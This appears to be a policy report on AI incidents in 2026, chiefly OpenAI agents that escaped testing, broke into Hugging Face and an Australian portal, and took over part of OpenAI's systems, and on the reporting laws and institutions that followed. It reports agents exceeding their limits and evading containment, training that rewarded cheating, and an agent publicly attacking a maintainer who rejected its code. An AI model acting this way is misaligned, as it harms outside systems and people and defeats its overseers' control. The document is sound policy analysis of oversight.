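California's reporting law did not help. State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout had clearly met that threshold by the end of November. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect at the start of 2027, use essentially the same definition.

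The European Union did better. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether the company had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure and serious property damage. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office had judged the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that both companies were under investigation. Some lawyers say the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover models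 that a company is only testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). If they are right, the strongest AI law in force doesn't cover the stage at which most of these incidents happened.

Outsiders learned most of what they know from the companies and from investigators the companies had invited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the breach. Three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the June alert and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

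State prosecutors could at least compel answers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. California's opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California's reporting law did not cover the breach. The state still sued OpenAI over it on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

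Lawsuits may make companies less willing to disclose what went wrong. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report records what engineers knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and a company's lawyers might advise it to leave such an admission out of future reports.

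### What governments and companies did next

The table covers the main responses. Some had reached the public only as news reports or announcements, so the dates are approximate in places.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August | EU's first formal requests to developers | Use of an existing law | Under way |
| September | Senate talks on an AI safety bill | Proposal | Not law |
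| September | US offer to China of a notification mechanism | Diplomatic proposal | No known agreement |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary commitment | Signed |
| 9 October | Super Intelligence Force's demand for disclosure | White House demand | No federal law clearly requires reports |
| Mid-October | Federal practices for AI incidents | Voluntary guidance | Published |
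| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Court case | Not decided |
| 18 November | Bill for a cyber and AI review board | Proposal | Not law |
| November | Dario Amodei's plan for frontier developers | Proposal | Not law |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). The convention on nuclear accidents adopted after Chernobyl had a similar purpose, but it followed much more preparatory work.

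President Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, in early October. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic notified the State Department about the visa forms, the task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty for companies that ignore it, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. The firmest federal language of the year followed one of the mildest incidents, perhaps because that incident involved the government's own website.

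### A federal definition of an AI incident

The most useful federal product so far is probably a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST (the US standards agency), NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) produced the document, and the renamed American AI centre wrote NIST's share.

Its control incidents are those in which an agent takes actions it wasn't instructed to take, and these breach its operator's limits, including the measures that keep it under human oversight. Cases where a hacker tricked the agent don't count, because the hacker instructed it. A control near miss stopped short of such a breach but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

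The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company, which makes it much broader than California's. The visa forms and the police tip would probably both qualify. So would some of what happened inside OpenAI in late May, when agents first reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the break-in. A binding duty to report such events could have alerted the government to the danger in time, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they had seen, which they did not fully do until July.

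The ten practices for developers run from preparation to reporting, and include giving agents only the access they need, expecting them to find and exploit security flaws, rehearsing the response to an incident, keeping evidence, and notifying the government. All ten are voluntary. The agencies did not include a scale for rating the severity of incidents, which they left to future work.

Preparation for this guidance began before the breach. On 14 May NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The White House had ordered work on the subject in a plan of July 2025. This earlier work helps explain how three agencies could publish within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, though the breach may have sped them up.

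### Congress and the companies

The review-board bill is bipartisan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The United States had a board that investigated major cyberattacks until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would partly restore that capacity, much as the White House restored its pandemic office in 2021.

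On 19 November, 26 members of the House formed a group on AI safety, citing the July breach and Anthropic's disclosures. Seven are Republicans, which Smalley considers notable because the White House opposes regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Two days earlier, senators from both parties had asked the director of national intelligence for a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks (Greig and Smalley, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, 2026). Their letter is mostly about attackers who use AI, which is a different problem from agents that break out unprompted. The two can be hard to tell apart. Several banks say they don't know whether the AI agents reaching their customers' accounts are rogue or have permission.

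Some developers now want more regulation. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wants the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, a technology executive interviewed for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said that smaller competitors may find the cost harder to absorb.

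Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. In September he called for a slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported, as did Elon Musk. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law for frontier developers with five main elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models.
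- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block training that it considered too risky.
- A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Trump has objected that slowing down would help China catch up.

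Sacks has a point, since a leading company can afford evaluators and delays that might put a smaller one out of business. But a rule can favour large companies and still prevent accidents. INPO suited the owners of nuclear plants too. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have made a difference in July, because they could have seen the message board in May and warned someone who would act on it. The waiting period would have done little, because the main model behind the breach was an internal prototype that escaped while OpenAI was testing it. That part of the plan addresses the speed of AI research, and the evidence on that comes from METR's work, not from the break-ins.

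### Was the breach a focusing event?

The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden as far as the public knew, was the first publicly known case of its kind, and revealed the possibility of much greater harm. Most officials learned the essential facts at about the same time as the public, although the FBI heard from Hugging Face before OpenAI disclosed its role.

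Its effect on the political agenda is less clear. A week after the disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found few people ready to acknowledge what it implied. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people familiar with the Senate talks, who said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The White House made its demand after the visa forms. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' finding that several events together tend to move policy more than one does. Each disclosure made it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake.

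The Option Space's conditions for an international agreement are only partly met, which suggests that national measures will come first. The immediate cause is fairly clear, and the harm crossed a border when an OpenAI agent entered the Australian portal. But governments' interests differ, with Europe enforcing its law while the White House resists regulation. Axios also reports that developers can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test, so there is no ready technical solution.

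### What the new measures can do

The scores below are judgements on what existed in early December. The EU's AI Office predates the incidents and appears for comparison.

| Body or measure | Mandate | Right to data | Lasting staff and money | Regular product | Route to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, from the White House | Partial, no stated penalties | Too new to tell | Not yet | Yes |
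| Federal practices | Partial, voluntary | No | Partial, existing agencies | No, one document | Partial |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, but lawyers dispute its reach | Yes | Partial | Yes |

The notification mechanism and the review board are only proposals, so neither passes any test yet. The AI Office comes closest to serious capacity. The incidents gave it something to investigate, but its powers come from a law that Europe passed in 2024, two years before the breach.

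An optimist could say that near misses are prompting the responses they should. Anthropic told the government about visa forms that nobody had noticed. OpenAI delayed its Astra model and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. American agencies have agreed on what a control incident is, and companies have published details that competitors can learn from. None of this happened after the near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977.

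A pessimist could say that most of what the incidents set off is announcements. If an American company kept a similar break-in secret tomorrow, it would probably break no AI-specific law, provided nobody died or was injured. The White House accord commits its signatories to "four layers" of controls and audits, but signing was voluntary. Companies also decided most of what outsiders could learn, including which week of July the investigators could study.

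The pessimist is closer to right about government powers, and the optimist about information sharing. AI companies have shared more than companies in other industries did after near misses, but they can stop whenever they choose, and California's lawsuit has just given them more reason to. It is too early to say that governments won't act. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that one industry coalition is already pressing the next Congress, in which Democrats take over the majority in January. INPO was created nine months after Three Mile Island, and the nine-month mark after OpenAI's disclosure falls in April 2027.

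## What to build before a major AI incident, and the case for waiting

The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage. Governments and companies still have to decide what to build before one does a lot, or whether to wait until they know more about what they are preparing for. The argument for building early has four premises:

1. A major AI incident is likely enough to be worth preparing for.
2. Capacity takes longer to build than an incident will allow.
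3. Capacity that exists beforehand reduces the harm.
4. Institutions can build it now.

Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely a major AI incident is. AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, so failures of control are no longer hypothetical, but none of these break-ins caused a disaster. Ordinary malicious software is the closest guide to the possible damage. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. Chatham House puts the worldwide cost at around $8 billion. An AI incident ten times as costly would be unprecedented in computing, and the main argument for expecting one is how fast the models are improving.

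In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) doubts that the recent failures show models outsmarting the people overseeing them. Thallam blames faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. That is partly right, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and let a test continue after an alert. But companies that neglect old standards while testing powerful agents are dangerous too. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system.

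Governments take far longer to build capacity than an incident takes to unfold. OpenAI's agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but developers could not register with the state until 10 November 2026. The European Union could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years after it proposed its AI Act. DARPA set up CERT within weeks of the Morris worm, but it already had the money and a software institute. A government that waits for a first major incident before building could still be ready for the second.

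The evidence that early capacity reduces harm is mixed, so any estimate of the benefit should be modest. South Korea had a working Covid test when it knew of 16 cases, but preparedness scores did not predict Covid deaths well. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff stopped an intrusion that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to prevent.

Whether institutions can build foresight capacity now depends on the kind of capacity. The early efforts on recombinant DNA, ozone, the Y2K bug and asteroids had some mix of a known date or probability, a small expert community, low costs for powerful interests and a visible event elsewhere. AI has a small expert community and, since July, visible events, but no known date or agreed probability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments on climate cooperation that show why this matters. Players must jointly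 pay enough to avert a disaster, and contributions collapse when nobody knows how much is enough, even among players who want to cooperate.

Monitoring places little burden on developers, while slowing down their training places a heavy one on them. The early efforts also relied on existing organisations with influence over the people who had to cooperate. The EU's AI Office has such influence, but the American testing centre doesn't. AI is therefore about as promising a case for early monitoring as recombinant DNA was, but a much harder case for early limits on training.

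### The case for waiting

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. While a technology is new, people could easily change its course but know too little about its effects to say how. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

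*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to California's AI law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

At least one bad rule has already spread from state to state. New York and Illinois largely adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, which turned out not to cover the Hugging Face breach. New York's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A fixed threshold like that covers fewer capable models as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

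The largest companies can also shape early rules more easily, because they employ most of the people who understand the subject. For that reason, California's law lets developers design their own safety practices. Regulators and outside advisers come from the same small community. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie guide, one has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but early rules from such a small group may mostly describe what the leading companies already do.

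Another objection is that general resilience is a better use of the money. WannaCry exploited a known flaw, and Chatham House calls it an avoidable crisis with a fairly simple fix. Updated software, good backups and hospitals that can work without computers help against criminals and hostile states as well as rogue agents. Just as an oil reserve is useful whichever strait closes, these measures help even if the forecasts about AI are wrong.

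These are good reasons to be careful about detailed controls, but much weaker reasons to delay monitoring, because Collingridge's dilemma comes from ignorance, which monitoring reduces. Singer and colleagues describe California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. A government that collects no evidence while it waits will learn little. Collingridge also advised choosing policies that are easy to correct, and a reporting form is easier to change than a licensing system whose licence holders will defend it. General resilience probably deserves the larger budget, since it protects against more dangers, but a hospital's backups can't show what an AI agent did inside a developer's network.

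### When early capacity pays for itself

A simple calculation gives the yearly chance of a major incident above which capacity is worth its cost:

break-even chance = yearly cost ÷ (loss from the incident × share of the loss avoided)

Suppose foresight capacity costs $100 million a year, somewhat more than Britain's AI Security Institute, and would cut the $100 billion loss from a major AI incident by 5%, or $5 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an incident is above 2%. If officials build early and the design is only half as effective because they know too little, the chance has to be above 4%.

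| Size of loss | Break-even chance if capacity avoids 5% | If it avoids 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion (WannaCry) | 25% a year | 50% a year |
| $100 billion | 2% a year | 4% a year |
| $2 trillion (asset values lost in the 2008 financial crisis) | 0.1% a year | 0.2% a year |

Incidents the size of WannaCry would justify spending on foresight capacity only if they were frequent, but even a remote chance of a loss on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis would justify it.

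This compares building with doing nothing, but people who want to wait usually mean to build later and better. Suppose the yearly chance of a $100 billion incident is 10%, and that two years of waiting would produce the design that avoids 5% of the loss instead of 2.5%. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the expected benefit after costs is:

| Choice | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| Build now and never improve the design | $1.5 billion |
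| Wait two years, then build the better design | $3.2 billion |
| Build now and improve the design after two years | $3.5 billion |

On these assumptions, waiting is better if an early design can never change, whatever the chance of an incident. If officials can improve the design later, building now is better whenever the yearly chance of an incident is above 4%. Whether the design can be changed therefore matters more to this choice than the $100 million does. An early law should include a date for reviewing its definitions and thresholds.

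The sums leave out what developers spend on compliance and what people lose when a useful model arrives late. They also leave out deaths, smaller incidents that the same capacity would help with, and the possibility that it would prevent an incident altogether. The 5% is an assumption with no data behind it. A ten-year average also hides the most likely experience, which is a run of years in which the capacity appears to achieve nothing and somebody proposes cutting it.

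### What developers should report

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
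4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", or legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that no binding AI rules required near-miss reports as of April 2026. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents. An accident shows what failed once, as Hoefer puts it, while many near misses can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

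Deciding which events count is difficult. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, includes any event that could have caused harm but did not. Almost any mistake by an AI agent could meet that definition. The federal definition from October is more practical because it requires a foreseeable or imminent risk.

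It matters that reporting rules cover training and testing, because most of the 2026 incidents began there. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have made reporting compulsory only for models already in use, which would have left out the Hugging Face breach. Developers can reasonably object that models misbehave constantly in training and that the details are trade secrets. A rule could meet both objections by covering only breaches of an operator's limits and keeping technical details confidential.

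It would still miss agents that other companies and individuals build. Matias and Zhang note that people had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. Their makers will need a much shorter form than OpenAI does.

### Candid reports and independent investigators

A company that fears a lawsuit has reason to report as little as it can. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The White House's task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical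 incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent.

New York instead exempts its incident reports from the state's public-records law. This prevents journalists and competitors from requesting the reports, but it also hides them from outside researchers who could learn from them. The exemption does not by itself keep the reports out of a lawsuit.

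Legal protection for reports could let a careless company escape responsibility by confessing. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but still allow the underlying facts as evidence. Similarly, people suing for damages after an air accident in the United States can't use the NTSB's final report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. The protection could also exclude late reports and deliberate violations, as the aviation reporting system does.

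An incident report is only the company's own account. LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that American state laws require developers to report certain incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, but a scheduled audit may come months after the evidence is gone. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation either, or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

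Investigators would need a legal right to choose which weeks to examine, a choice OpenAI made for them after the July breach. They would also need records of what each agent did, stored where neither the agent nor a manager could alter them. The voluntary federal practices recommend such logs, though they cost money to keep and may contain customers' private data. A fixed storage period and limits on access would help with both problems.

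Better records would also help victims find out whose agent attacked them. Hugging Face might have learned that the intruders were OpenAI's agents if their traffic had carried an identifying tag. But an agent that is already breaking rules, or a person misusing one, may remove the tag, so records held by the developer are a necessary backup.

Some people doubt that investigators could learn much from an AI incident. If Anyone Builds It's page *Will there be warning shots?*, which supports a book arguing for a halt to frontier AI development, compares AI developers with alchemists who saw colleagues go mad but could not identify the poison. NASA could trace the Apollo 1 fire to particular wires and a leaking coolant pipe, but nobody can find the equivalent fault inside a model. This limits what investigators can learn, yet they did find causes of the July breach, including training that had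 rewarded cheating and an alert that staff had dismissed. A company can fix both without understanding everything inside the model.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents. Five needed escalation, two called for an alert and three needed no international response. The exercise also exposed four weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's law:

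- Most rules wait for confirmed harm. If someone steals a model, the developer may see the theft but not what the thief does with it later. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, one case of smallpox is enough to require notification.
- The rules judge each incident separately. In one case, people used the Grok image generator to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image might rate as moderate harm, but together they were severe. EU financial rules make firms combine related computer failures that share a cause.
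- Some thresholds are impractical. Developers can't easily measure "serious harm to a person's health", while California's figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, leave out many harmful incidents.
- Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that treats any such harm as an emergency would be in force permanently, so Gomez and colleagues would respond to an unusual change in the rate.

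They would escalate three kinds of event immediately, before any harm occurs: a model assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone stealing a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They argue that an early trigger makes sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

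This test was small, and the people who ran it were assessing their own criteria. Other assessors might have classified some incidents differently. "Loss of control" needs a definition clear enough for a tired employee to apply at night, because the wording affects how incidents are classified. In one incident that counted only as an alert, an AI agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

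Companies need triggers as well. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand to stop a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, its staff would not have had to decide on 27 June whether the test could continue. But a badly chosen trigger can do harm. Investors in American money market funds rushed to withdraw before a threshold took effect, and an AI developer might design its tests to stay just below a reporting threshold. The people who set a trigger should therefore expect to revise it.

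### Finding ten real warnings in 10,000 reports

More reporting produces more false alarms. Suppose a government office receives 10,000 reports in a year, and 10 describe true precursors of a major incident. An automatic filter catches 90% of the true precursors and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- true precursors flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- other reports flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 = about 500

The office now has about 509 flagged reports, of which 9 are real, or fewer than one in 50. If each report takes an expert two days to investigate, the office needs four or five experts working on them full-time for a year. Those experts also have to stay alert after dozens of false alarms in a row.

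A second stage of review changes this greatly. The table compares a strict reviewer, who has the same error rates as the filter, with a lenient one, who keeps 99% of true precursors and wrongly passes 20% of the others.

| Stage | Reports remaining | True precursors | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the filter | 509 | 9 | 2% |
| After strict review | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| After lenient review | 109 | 9 | 8% |

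Strict review produces a manageable list but misses another real warning. Lenient review is safer if the next step is something easy, such as a phone call to the developer. For comparison, NASA's aviation system issues about 36 alerts per 10,000 reports. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the filter's, but a reviewer who reads only the same summary as the filter will be misled by many of the same reports. The second stage therefore needs new information, such as the agent's logs.

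Incident monitoring also needs people who can judge what a pattern of incidents means. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes expert panels that would place each type of AI harm in one of six phases, ranging from no recorded cases, through rapid growth, to rare and controlled cases. Each phase would suggest different measures, such as closer monitoring at first and compulsory audits later.

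They prefer panels to automatic counts because a count combines how risky each use is, how many uses there are, and how many incidents people report. If incidents double while use grows fourfold, the risk per use has halved. Abraham and colleagues tested the idea on driverless cars, for which California requires collision reports and records the miles driven. Their database of news reports held 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average delay of 170 days, and was not enough on its own to determine the level of risk.

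The approach suits frequent harms such as fraud with faked video. It will help less with a catastrophe that has never happened, because every such danger starts in the phase with no recorded cases. The paper stresses that this phase means only that nobody has found a case.

### Drills, drafted laws and steady money

Incident reports are of little use if nobody knows what to do with them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government create an AI emergency unit, run regular drills and station inspectors at AI developers, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. It also recommended a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. Two years later, OpenAI reported a breach of an Australian government system by writing to a public inbox, a problem that a short drill could have revealed.

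Companies and agencies also need to know each other's plans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the three activities in its title as separate tools. Mengesha concentrates on response and proposes a registry that would work like this:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control.
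2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies each file a plan stating what they would do, when, and with what resources.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

A cloud provider might discover that a developer's plan depends on the provider shutting down thousands of machines within an hour. Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a firm promise limits what they can do later and may reveal something to competitors. Mengesha suggests keeping the plans confidential and making companies post a bond, which they lose if they don't act when the conditions they set for themselves are met. No one has tried this for AI, and a plan that seems sound can still fail. Drills help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal, and Britain had not finished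 doing so when Covid arrived.

Laws drafted in advance can save time after an incident, when political attention is brief. Chatham House recommends agreeing beforehand on frameworks that governments can activate quickly, and the IAEA's voluntary guidelines served this purpose after Chernobyl. But politicians may pass whatever is ready, whether or not it fits, as Congress did with much of the Patriot Act. Publishing a draft early gives opponents time to find its faults. An emergency law should expire unless legislators renew it after an investigation.

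All of this needs funding that continues after attention fades. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, live monitoring decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. A fee on frontier developers would avoid yearly budget negotiations, though a similar fee did not protect the Office of Financial Research. An international agreement could instead require each member to have a minimum number of qualified AI investigators, as the IEA requires its members to hold minimum oil stocks.

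### Failures that give no warning

There might be no useful near miss before the worst AI failure. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, developers might say they needed to build better AI quickly for defence. Smaller warnings, such as AI escape attempts, might not help either, because each would seem only slightly worse than the last.

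Even a clear warning might not slow a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors who would both suffer if either deployed a catastrophic AI. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and a catastrophe costs each side 1,000:

- deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120
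- letting the rival deploy first: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Both results are terrible, but going first is better by 80. If the loss from the catastrophe is 10,000 instead, going first is still better by 80, because the extra loss falls on both sides no matter who deploys. Tan concludes that smaller disasters will not deter either side from racing as long as the winner takes everything. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize.

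The result depends on assuming that the rival will go ahead anyway and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Tan notes that an earlier model found stable cooperation when competitors could still choose whether to race. People have also reacted more strongly to AI warnings than *If Anyone Builds It* predicted in August 2025, when it called the response so far "a collective shrug". After the July breach, OpenAI delayed a model, and leaders of several AI developers supported a slowdown.

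Still, no one can rule out a failure without warning, and reporting systems would be little help against it. The break-even calculation doesn't apply either, because it assumes that people survive to recover part of the loss. If this danger is real, it is a reason to act sooner, but on different measures. For example, the resident evaluators and the power to block training in Dario Amodei's plan would not depend on an earlier incident. These measures are also the most exposed to Collingridge's dilemma, because officials would have to restrain a valuable technology before anyone had seen the harm.
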